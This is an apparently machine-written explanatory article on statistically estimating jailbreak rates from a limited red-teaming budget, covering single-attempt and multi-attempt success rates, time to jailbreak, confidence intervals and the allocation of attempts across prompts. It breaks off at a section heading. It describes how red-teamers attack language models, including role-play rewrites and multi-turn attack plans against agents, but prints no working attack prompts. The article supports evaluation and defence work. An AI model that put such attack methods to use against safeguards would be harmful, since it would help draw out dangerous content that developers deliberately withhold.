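# Estimating jailbreak rates from a limited red-teaming budget

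## What does a jailbreak rate measure?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or defaming a private person. A jailbreak is an input that gets around this training and draws out what the model would otherwise withhold. Red-teamers attack a model to find such weaknesses. They traditionally wanted to learn which attacks work, but now they increasingly report a jailbreak rate as well, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Researchers mostly call this rate the attack success rate, or ASR.

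A jailbreak rate of 20% has no definite meaning until the evaluator says which prompts it covers and how many tries each prompt gets. Once both are set, the rate is an ordinary statistical quantity, and an evaluator with a limited budget can ask how well a small test estimates it.

### The parts of a test

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) started from 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. They rewrote the requests with known attack techniques such as role-play and sent both versions to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A panel of other language models, calibrated against human labels, judged whether each response was unsafe. Across the eight models and the eleven attacks in the analysis, 11.08% of responses to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of responses to the rewritten ones.

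In any jailbreak test, the population is all the adversarial prompts the evaluator wants to know about. The target model is the model under test. The judge is the person or model that labels responses safe or unsafe. An attempt is one labeled response from the target model, so each turn in a conversation counts as one attempt.

The budget is the number of attempts the evaluator can pay for. It can be a strict limit or hold only on average. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach, giving each prompt its own cap on attempts and requiring the expected total of the caps to stay within the budget. Counting attempts is a simplification. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that two attacks using the same number of responses can differ a good deal in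 cost, because some attacks also need helper models or heavy computation.

Language models usually sample their responses at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. We write $p(x)$ for the probability that one attempt with prompt $x$ yields unsafe output. Jailbreak rates follow from these probabilities.

It would be a mistake to read $p(x)$ as a property of the prompt alone. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an attempt as a chain of random steps: an attacker turns a harmful request into an adversarial prompt, the target model responds, and a judge returns 1 or 0. If the attacker draws a fresh rewording each time, then $x$ is the original request and $p(x)$ averages over the rewordings. A new system prompt, a different sampling setting or another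 judge can each change $p(x)$. (Judges also make mistakes, which distort the rate and need a correction of their own; the formulas below take the labels as right.)

### One attempt or many

Let $X$ be a prompt drawn at random from the population. The single-attempt jailbreak rate is the average of the per-prompt probabilities,

$$E[p(X)],$$

and it is what papers usually mean by ASR without a suffix, or by ASR@1. It is the chance that a random prompt, tried once, produces unsafe output.

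Real attackers can try again. If attempts with prompt $x$ are independent, each one fails with probability $1-p(x)$, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p(x))^K$, and so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p(x))^K$. Averaging over the population gives the jailbreak rate within $K$ attempts, or ASR@K:

$$E\big[1-(1-p(X))^K\big].$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a prompt with $p=0.01$, which has a 1% chance of succeeding in one attempt and about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, even though the chance per attempt stays the same. The rate within $K$ attempts is also a fraction of prompts, not of responses, so a prompt that succeeds once in 100 attempts counts as much as one that succeeds every time.

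The same team measured how much the two rates can differ. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, with no attack applied. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether each response refused and, if not, how specific and convincing it was. The judge found no successes when the team took one response per request, but when they took 100, it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand put that share at roughly 42%. Both 0% and 50% correctly describe what the judge recorded for these 50 requests, though the exact figures should not carry much weight because they come from one run on one small model.

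A small artificial population makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and it will serve as the running example. Half of its prompts are easy, with $p=0.5$, and half are hard, with $p=0.01$. The single-attempt rate is

$$0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.01=0.255,$$

or 25.5%. Within 10 attempts, an easy prompt succeeds with probability $1-0.5^{10}=0.9990$ and a hard one with probability $1-0.99^{10}=0.0956$, so the rate within 10 attempts is

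$$0.5\times0.9990+0.5\times0.0956=0.547,$$

or 54.7%.

The order of operations matters here. An evaluator who knew only the 25.5% might put it straight into the formula and get $1-0.745^{10}$, which is 94.7%. That answer is 40 points too high. It would be right if every prompt had $p=0.255$, but in this population ten attempts are far more than the easy half needs and far too few for most of the hard half. Populations with the same single-attempt rate can differ enormously after ten attempts:

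| Population | Single-attempt rate | Rate within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 0.255 | 25.5% | 94.7% |
| Half the prompts have p = 0.5, half have p = 0.01 | 25.5% | 54.7% |
| 25.5% of prompts always succeed, the rest never do | 25.5% | 25.5% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits. The curve $1-(1-p)^{10}$ rises steeply at first and then flattens, so for a given average $p(x)$, any spread around that average lowers the rate within 10 attempts.

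Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in real models. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two sizes of Llama 2, under each of 49 sampling configurations. The configurations varied temperature, which controls how random the responses are, along with other settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Raising the temperature changed the distribution of $p(x)$ across prompts while hardly changing its average. At low temperature, many prompts had a success probability of practically zero, so retrying them hardly helped. At higher temperature, more of them had a small positive probability, while other prompts became less likely to succeed.

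### The time to jailbreak

Both rates so far fix the number of attempts in advance. An alternative is to record when the first success comes. Davidov and colleagues define the time to jailbreak as

$$T=\min\{j\ge 1:\ \text{attempt } j \text{ yields unsafe output}\},$$

with $T$ infinite if no attempt ever succeeds. For independent attempts with a constant $p(x)$, $T$ follows the geometric distribution, $P(T=k)=(1-p(x))^{k-1}p(x)$, whose mean is $1/p(x)$. An easy prompt in the running example takes 2 attempts on average and a hard one takes 100.

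The distribution of $T$ over the whole population gives both of the earlier rates, since the rate within $K$ attempts is $P(T\le K)$. In the running example, this probability is 25.5% at one attempt, 38.5% at two, 50.9% at five, 54.7% at ten and 81.7% at a hundred. It rises quickly while the easy prompts are succeeding, then much more slowly. Almost every prompt that hasn't succeeded after ten attempts is a hard one, so the eleventh attempt succeeds for only about 1% of those remaining, even though no prompt's $p(x)$ has changed.

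The more important reason to work with $T$ is that it is well defined even when attempts are not independent, because it depends only on which unsafe response came first. In a conversation, the model's next response depends on what came before, and an attacker who meets a refusal changes course. No single $p(x)$ then holds on every turn, so the formula $1-(1-p)^K$ does not apply. Suppose each of two turns, taken by itself, yields unsafe output 10% of the time. The chance of a jailbreak within two turns is 19% if the turns are independent, but only 10% if the second turn always repeats the outcome of the first.

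Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, apply this idea to attacks on agents, which are language models that can operate software tools. Their automated attacker writes a plan with several phases and follows it for up to ten turns. If the plan fails, the attacker tries a new one, up to ten plans in all. They measure time in plans instead of turns, which is legitimate as long as the evaluator states it. They call $P(T>s)$ the survival function and $P(T\le s)$ the discovery function. The usual success rate is the value of the discovery function at the last plan.

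Two models can have the same jailbreak rate within a budget even if one is typically jailbroken much sooner. To capture this difference, Talokar and colleagues add up the discovery curve over the budget, $\sum_{s=1}^{S}P(T\le s)$, and call the sum the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. With a budget of ten attempts, the two-group population scores 4.77 out of a possible 10. A population in which the same 54.7% of prompts were all first jailbroken on the tenth attempt would score 0.55. The two have identical rates within 10 attempts, but an attacker limited to three attempts would jailbreak many prompts in the first population and none in the second.

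### Estimands, estimators and error

The single-attempt rate, the rate within $K$ attempts and the distribution of $T$ are all estimands, which are population quantities that an evaluation is meant to estimate. An estimator is a rule that turns test results into a guess at the estimand, and an estimate is the resulting number. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow this vocabulary from clinical trial guidelines. They ask evaluators to specify the population, how the data come in, what is measured on each item and how to combine the measurements before choosing an estimator. They argue that evaluations too often compute a benchmark score without stating what it is meant to estimate.

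Repeating the same evaluation many times with fresh random draws would give varying estimates. Bias is the difference between their average and the estimand, and an estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and for an unbiased estimator it gives the typical distance of an estimate from the truth.

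Binette and Reiter show, with an example from outside language models, that an estimate can be biased even when the sample is random. They had two programs sort 400 photographs of 40 people by identity, and scored each program from 0 to 1. On the full set, one program scored 0.87 and the other 0.73. They then simulated an evaluator who checks only 10 randomly chosen people, and repeated this 20,000 times. The estimates for the better program averaged 0.87, which is correct, but those for the worse program averaged 0.90, and the evaluator picked the worse program 66% of the time. The estimator was biased because the score behaves differently on small collections than on large ones.

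The shortcut that gave 94.7% in the running example is biased in the same way. Sampling more prompts would shrink its standard error, but the estimate would converge to 94.7% instead of the estimand, 54.7%.

### Which prompts the rate is about

An evaluator can treat a set of test prompts as the whole population or as a sample from a larger one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, bases its analysis on this distinction. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The report covers accuracy on question sets, but the same reasoning applies directly to jailbreak rates.

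For a fixed benchmark of $n$ prompts, the single-attempt rate is the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p(x_i)$. The only uncertainty in estimating it comes from the randomness of the responses, and enough attempts on every prompt would remove almost all of it. An estimate for a wider population has a second source of error, the random selection of prompts. Suppose an evaluator draws ten prompts at random from the two-group population and gets seven easy ones. The true rate of that ten-prompt benchmark is 35.3%. Even if unlimited attempts measured that rate exactly, it would still be almost ten points above the population's 25.5%. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the work by Keller and colleagues, accordingly shows wider 95% intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models in its comparison may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not in the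 wider population of questions.

Generalizing from a sample to a population requires a reason to think the sample resembles the population, such as random selection. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explicitly assumes that test questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen super-population, and recommends a standard error on that basis. This assumption is hard to defend for many jailbreak tests. Maple and colleagues chose their 264 requests by screening how several models behaved on them, then having people review whether each request could be turned into an attack. They also took 24 requests from each of eleven kinds of harm, which gives the kinds equal weight however often real attackers pursue them. These are sensible ways to build a benchmark, but they do not make 18.65% an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the world.

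In the two-group population, selecting different prompts can change the measured rate even when the target model and every $p(x)$ stay the same. If a screening step favors prompts that have worked before, so that 80% of the chosen set is easy, the single-attempt rate on the set is 40.2%. If the people building the set prefer prompts that current models resist, so that only 20% is easy, the rate is 10.8%. The standard error does not account for this selection, because it describes how estimates would vary across random draws, and these prompts were not drawn at random.

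A convenience set can also include prompts that do not belong to its intended population. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 types of policy violation, and found that many did not ask for anything a provider forbids. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A high jailbreak rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

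The population also includes attack settings. Most attacks come in many variants, and a test usually runs one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attack on three target models and found that all the tested configurations of an attack together had 18 to 33 percentage points more coverage than the best single configuration.

An evaluator who wants a wider claim therefore has to start from a population that can be sampled, such as a log of real user prompts or an automated attack generator, then draw from it at random and keep every prompt drawn. The resulting rate holds for that log or generator. Extending it to the prompts of next year's attackers requires a separate argument that can't be derived from the test results.

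## How precise is a rate from a random sample, and should the budget buy more prompts or more attempts?

An evaluator who can draw prompts at random still has to decide how many to draw and how many attempts to make on each. If attempts are the only cost and the goal is to estimate the single-attempt rate, it is best to draw as many prompts as the budget allows and try each one once. Repeated attempts become worthwhile when new prompts are expensive. On a fixed benchmark, they instead show how far the unseen runs might differ from the observed ones.

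### One attempt per prompt

Suppose the evaluator draws $n$ prompts independently and tries each once. Write $\mu$ for the single-attempt rate $E[p(X)]$. Each attempt yields unsafe output with probability $\mu$, however widely $p(x)$ varies, because the draw of the prompt is part of the chance. The number of jailbreaks therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the share of jailbreaks in the sample, $\hat\mu$, is an unbiased estimator of $\mu$ with standard error

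$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}.$$

In the two-group population, where $\mu$ is 25.5%, 100 prompts give a standard error of 4.4 percentage points and 1,000 prompts give 1.4. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

Evaluators usually turn the standard error into a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method whose intervals would contain the estimand in 95% of repeated evaluations. The textbook formula, $\hat\mu\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/n}$, substitutes $\hat\mu$ for the unknown $\mu$ in the standard error. It relies on the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which is poor when jailbreaks are few. If the evaluator finds no jailbreaks, the interval has zero width, even though $\mu$ could still be above zero.

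The Wilson interval keeps the unknown $\mu$ in the standard error. It contains every $\mu$ for which the distance $|\hat\mu-\mu|$ is at most $z\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}$, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Solving that quadratic gives

$$\frac{\hat\mu+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval skips the normal approximation and works from the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have that probability. This interval contains the truth at least 95% of the time whatever $\mu$ is, but it is often wider than necessary. For 100 prompts, the three rules give:

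| Jailbreaks in 100 prompts | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 25 | 16.5% to 33.5% | 17.5% to 34.3% | 16.9% to 34.7% |

A larger sample does not reliably improve the normal interval's coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the count can only be a whole number. When an evaluator finds exactly one jailbreak, the interval reaches just past 0.5% with 591 prompts but stops just short of it with 592. This result occurs in about 15% of evaluations, which accounts for the drop.

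Textbooks often permit the normal interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check this condition, since it depends on the unknown rate. The condition is also too weak, because even with a threshold of 10, the worst coverage in the limit of large samples is at most 92.6%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one for up to 40 trials. For more trials, they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, which at 95% confidence amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data before applying the normal formula.

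Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached a similar conclusion for language model evaluations. They simulated tests whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found that nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. Few of those rates were close to zero, so the normal interval's coverage is probably worse for a well-defended model. They also found that the Wilson interval performed well, and they considered Clopper-Pearson too conservative. But for a claim that a jailbreak rate is low, Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage may be worth the extra width, especially since the Wilson interval's coverage can fall below the nominal level when the true rate is very close to zero.

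### After zero jailbreaks

If the true rate is $\mu$, the chance of seeing no jailbreak in $n$ independently drawn prompts is $(1-\mu)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$\mu_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A test with 0 jailbreaks in 300 prompts therefore still allows a rate of about 1%. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a single jailbreak. (The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is a little wider, reaching 1.2% after 0 of 300, because it reserves half of its 5% error for the lower end.)

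When a sample contains no harmful output, the lower bound on the rate is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probability of harmful output at two temperatures. At one temperature, no samples were harmful and the lower bound stayed at zero. At the other, four samples were harmful, and the bounds jumped as each one appeared.

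The 300 attempts must each use a different prompt. If the evaluator instead draws 30 prompts and tries each ten times, again without a jailbreak, the bound on the single-attempt rate is 9.5%. The other 270 attempts don't lower this bound, because if 9.5% of prompts always succeeded and the rest never did, repeating a prompt would always give the same result, and a draw of 30 prompts would have a 5% chance of including none that succeed.

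### Several attempts per prompt

Now let the evaluator draw $n$ prompts and make $m$ independent attempts at each. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of attempts at prompt $i$ that yield unsafe output, and let $\hat\mu$ be the average of these shares. Two sources of chance affect each $\hat p_i$. The prompt itself is a random draw, which contributes the variance of $p(X)$ across the population. Given the prompt, the $m$ responses are random too, and a share of $m$ attempts has variance $p(1-p)/m$. The law of total variance adds the first to the average of the second, and averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides the sum by $n$:

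$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(V+\frac{W}{m}\right),\qquad V=\operatorname{Var}(p(X)),\quad W=E[p(X)(1-p(X))].$$

More attempts shrink only the second term, whereas more prompts shrink both. In the two-group population, every prompt is 0.245 away from the average, so $V=0.245^2=0.0600$. The within-prompt part is $W=0.5\times0.25+0.5\times0.0099=0.1300$. With 1,000 attempts to spend:

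| Attempts per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 500 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 7.8 points |

More generally, for a budget of $B=nm$ attempts, the variance is $(mV+W)/B$, which rises with $m$ whenever prompts differ at all. In this population, the main uncertainty is how many easy prompts the sample happens to contain, and more attempts at the same prompts do not reduce it.

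If the evaluator is limited to 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.4 points with one attempt per prompt, 2.7 with ten, and 2.4 with unlimited attempts. Repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of at most $1+W/V$, which is 3.2 here. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this maximum for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt templates. After excluding two models with irregular settings, they found a median of only 1.34, so repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little within-problem variation to average out.

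Harmful requests can show a similar split, although Zhou and colleagues tested programming problems at a low temperature, 0.3. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without added attacks, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and had another model label each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of requests received different labels across five random seeds at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. So even at the higher temperature, at least three quarters of the requests got the same label all five times.

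Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single response matched the reference label, which he built from many samples, only 90.3% of the time. This is a good reason to repeat prompts when the evaluator wants a verdict on each one, but a weaker reason when the goal is a population rate, because one attempt per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of that rate and the errors on single prompts partly cancel.

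Five identical labels also can't distinguish a prompt that never succeeds from one that succeeds 1% of the time. This difference hardly affects the single-attempt rate but greatly affects the rate within 100 attempts. An evaluator who tries each prompt only once learns nothing about how $p(x)$ varies across prompts, so a method that predicts the rate after many more attempts, such as the one from Feng and colleagues, needs its own choice of $m$.

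The direct way to measure the rate within $K$ attempts is to try every prompt up to $K$ times and record whether any attempt succeeded. Each prompt then gives one yes-or-no outcome, so the binomial formulas apply with $n$ as the number of prompts. In the two-group population, 100 prompts with ten attempts each estimate the 54.7% rate with a standard error of 5.0 points. An evaluator who collects 100 responses to each of 50 requests, and finds at least one success for half of the requests, has 5,000 responses but only 50 yes-or-no outcomes. If the requests were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% Wilson interval for that population's rate within 100 attempts would run from 37% to 63%.

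*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against lowering the temperature, instead of repeating attempts, to reduce within-prompt noise. In its hypothetical example, each question has two possible answers, and the chance of a correct one is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $V=1/12$ and $W=1/6$. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question becomes a certain pass or fail. $W$ falls to zero, but $V$ rises to $1/4$. With one attempt per question, the total variance is still $1/4$, but repeating attempts can no longer reduce it. The new temperature can also change the rate itself, so the result may not apply to the model configuration in use.

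### When each new prompt has its own cost

A good adversarial prompt can be costly to write and review, while another attempt at an existing prompt may cost very little. Let a new prompt cost $c_p$ and an attempt cost $c_a$, so the budget is $B=n(c_p+mc_a)$. Substituting for $n$ in the variance formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{B}\left(V+\frac{W}{m}\right)(c_p+mc_a).$$

Multiplied out, the expression contains one term that grows with $m$, $Vc_am$, and one that shrinks, $Wc_p/m$. They are equal at the minimum:

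$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{W}{V}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_a}}.$$

If a new prompt in the two-group population costs as much as ten attempts, the optimal number of attempts per prompt, $m^*$, is 4.7. With one attempt per prompt, a budget worth 1,000 attempts covers about 91 prompts and gives a standard error of 4.6 points. With five attempts per prompt, it covers about 67 prompts and the standard error is 3.6 points. With ten, it covers 50 prompts and the standard error is 3.8 points. Because five and ten attempts give similar standard errors, the evaluator does not need to find the optimum exactly.

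For the programming problems, where $W$ was small relative to $V$, Zhou and colleagues calculated that repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. Five runs per problem would be optimal only if a new problem cost about 88 runs. In their setting, they see the main reason to repeat as separating $V$ from $W$, which is impossible with one run per problem, and treat precision as secondary. Two or three runs per problem are enough for a rough estimate of both. An evaluator can estimate $W$ by averaging $\frac{m}{m-1}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ over the prompts, then estimate $V$ by subtracting this estimate, divided by $m$, from the sample variance of the $\hat p_i$. A small pilot with repeated attempts can provide the ratio of $W$ to $V$ used to calculate $m^*$.

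Repeated attempts can be more useful for comparing two models on the same questions than for estimating a single model's rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in such comparisons the noise from random answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when their scores are subtracted.

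### Counting repeats as if they were new prompts

A common mistake is to put all $nm$ responses into the binomial formula as though each came from a different prompt. The resulting variance is $(V+W)/(nm)$. The correct variance is larger by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{V}{V+W}.$$

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how similar the outcomes of attempts at the same prompt are. It is 0 if all prompts have the same $p(x)$ and 1 if every prompt either always succeeds or never does.

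The two-group population has $\rho=0.316$, which gives a design effect of 3.84 for 100 prompts with ten attempts each. The evaluator who pools the 1,000 responses reports a standard error of 1.4 points when the true figure is 2.7. The resulting nominal 95% interval is about half as wide as it should be and would contain the true rate only about 68% of the time. The 1,000 responses estimate the population rate about as precisely as 260 single attempts at separate prompts would. Zhou and colleagues saw the same problem in real data with a median $\rho$ of 0.744, where pooling five runs per problem also made the intervals about half as wide as they should be.

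Repeated ratings by a judge have the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by a language model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings, and treating them as independent understated the standard error by a factor of about 2.7.

The remedy is simple. Average the attempts within each prompt, then compute the standard error from the $n$ averages:

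$$\widehat{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

This formula needs no separate estimate of $V$ or $W$. However, an interval based on it relies on a normal approximation, so it can be inaccurate when counts are small. The formula also gives zero when every $\hat p_i$ is zero.

Prompts themselves can also come in groups. If an evaluator rewrites one harmful request in ten ways, the ten prompts are likely to succeed or fail together, and a random sample of requests is not a random sample of independent prompts. The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

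$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on prompt $i$, $\bar s$ is the average score and $c$ runs over the groups. If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of a mathematics test that poses each question in ten languages, much like one request disguised in ten ways. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 for the formula that ignored the groups. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the one that ignored the groups.

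According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and some benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. A jailbreak set built from three public collections has this weakness even if it contains a thousand prompts. The evaluator can measure how much the rate varies among prompts within a collection, but can't reliably estimate from three collections how a fourth would differ.

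### Repeats on a fixed benchmark

For a fixed benchmark, the prompts are the whole population, so $V$ is no longer a source of error. With $m$ attempts at each of the $n$ prompts, the variance is $W/(nm)$, where $W$ is now the average of $p(1-p)$ over the benchmark.

When a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard prompts with ten attempts each, the estimated jailbreak rate has a standard error of 1.1 points for those 100 prompts and 2.7 points for the wider population of prompts. The pooled binomial formula gives 1.4 points, which is wrong for both. In the programming data, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set of problems.

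As long as every prompt gets the same number of attempts, the precision on a fixed benchmark depends only on the total number of attempts. But an evaluator who tries each prompt once can't estimate $W$. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts succeed. The rate is exact if those 50 always succeed and the other 50 never do, but it could easily be off by five points if every prompt has $p=0.5$. The data look the same in both cases, so a cautious interval has to allow for the second.

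*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this observation. The method runs every prompt once, repeats a random subset and uses the disagreements between repeats to set the width of the interval. The paper is a preprint, and its experiments use records of coding problems, maths problems and software agents, not jailbreaks.

They start from a table of $M$ tasks with $L$ planned runs each, where every cell has a fixed outcome whether or not the evaluator observes it. They estimate the average over all $ML$ cells. Only the evaluator's choice of cells is random, so the method doesn't need to assume that runs are independent. They call a 95% interval honest if it contains this average at least 95% of the time for every possible table.

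One of their theorems shows the problem with sampling only one run per task. Take $L=5$ runs per task and compare two kinds of table. In the first, all five runs of a task agree, and each task is a success with probability 2/5. In the second, every task has exactly two successes in five. Sampling one random run per task gives data with the same distribution in both cases. The observed share is exactly the true score in the first table, but the true score in the second is 40% regardless of the data. A valid interval must therefore contain both the observed share and 40% most of the time. When the number of tasks $M$ is large, its average width must then be at least about $0.29/\sqrt{M}$ on some table where the estimate has no error.

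Repeats help because they measure $W$ directly. Two independent attempts at a prompt disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so frequent disagreement means high within-prompt variance, and rare disagreement limits how large it can be. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the evaluator repeats $t$ of the tasks, the best achievable width shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{M(t+1)}}$$

when all runs within each task agree. More exactly, this is the rate for the average width on the worst such table, among intervals that stay honest for every table. Repeating a fixed fraction of the tasks thus improves the rate from $1/\sqrt M$ to $1/M$. No rule for choosing runs in light of earlier results can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. If the evaluator may skip some tasks and spend the savings on repeats, the rate becomes $1/\sqrt{M(t+\sqrt M)}$, which is better when $t$ is small.

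Their simplest interval, called Audit, shows how the disagreements enter. Let $d$ be the number of repeated tasks whose two runs disagree, and let $U$ be an upper confidence limit on the expected value of $d$. At 95% confidence, $U$ is 3.7 when $d=0$ (provided $t$ is at least that large). The half-width is

$$r=a+\sqrt{2xV_U+a^2},\qquad V_U=\min\left\{\frac{1}{4M},\ \frac{(L-1)U}{2LMt}\right\},$$

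with $x=\log 80$ and $a=(L-1)x/(3LM)$. For 880 tasks, five planned runs and 220 repeats, the formula gives about ±1.0 point with no disagreements and ±2.7 points with 22. An evaluator who drew 1,100 of the 4,400 cells completely at random would get about ±2.6 points if half of all runs succeeded. Audit therefore wins clearly when disagreements are very rare and loses its advantage when a tenth of the repeats disagree. A low rate also reduces the gain. If only 5% of runs succeeded, plain random sampling would already give about ±1.1 points.

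For their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues used a tighter interval called Joint, which bounds the error in the score and the number of disagreements together. They took recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with five outcomes for each of 880 tasks in 16 model configurations. They simulated limited budgets by drawing 1,000 partial samples of these results at each budget, and compared Joint with the interval from uniform random sampling of the same number of outputs.

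| Repeated tasks | Total outputs | Median width relative to uniform sampling | Configurations where Joint was narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 1.56 | 0 of 16 |
| 15 | 895 | 0.97 | 9 of 16 |
| 88 | 968 | 0.81 | 14 of 16 |
| 220 | 1,100 | 0.69 | 15 of 16 |
| 880 | 1,760 | 0.68 | 14 of 16 |

At 1,100 outputs, the median reduction in interval width was 30.6%. The median reduction in the estimates' mean squared error was 87%, largely because covering every task removes the variation caused by sampling tasks. To isolate the effect of the disagreements, Cheng and colleagues also computed an interval from the same outputs without the disagreement count. Joint's median width was 42.5% of that interval's. Joint's intervals still contained the true score in at least 99% of the samples in every configuration.

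It helped that the benchmark was large and that, in the median configuration, 89% of the tasks had the same outcome in all five runs. In constructed examples with no disagreement and about a tenth of the tasks repeated, the theoretically guaranteed interval was 31% wider than uniform sampling's at 128 tasks and 34% narrower at 512. Many jailbreak sets have only 100 or 200 requests. Skipping tasks gave wider intervals than uniform sampling in all 16 configurations at each of the four budgets where the design used it, despite its better theoretical rate.

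The interval also covers only the planned runs. To extend it to the average probability on new runs of the same tasks, Cheng and colleagues assume that the runs are independent and widen the interval. With 4,400 planned runs, this adds about 2 percentage points on each side if the evaluator accepts another 5% chance of error. That is more than the half-width of an Audit interval with no disagreements.

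Joint did much worse when each run was a long series of attempts, the case most like a jailbreak rate within $K$ attempts. Using records of up to 1,000 responses per run, Cheng and colleagues compared Joint with uniform sampling under the same maximum budget. Joint's intervals were narrower in only 27 of 528 conditions, and their median width was 51% greater. With agents allowed up to two episodes per run, Joint's intervals were narrower in 6 of 144 conditions. Both comparisons were planned after the outcomes were seen, but that would be more likely to favor Joint than to count against it. Long runs are hard for any method under a strict budget because, if the deciding event can come at the last attempt, the evaluator must reserve enough budget for all $K$ attempts to learn a single outcome.

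## How does stopping early distort the rate?

Evaluators rarely run every attempt they could. They move on from a prompt once it has produced unsafe output, drop a prompt that keeps failing to produce any, or end the whole test when the result looks clear. This saves attempts, but it makes the number of attempts depend on the results, which violates an assumption of the formulas for random samples. The size of the error depends on the stopping rule and the quantity being estimated.

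### Ending a prompt at its first jailbreak

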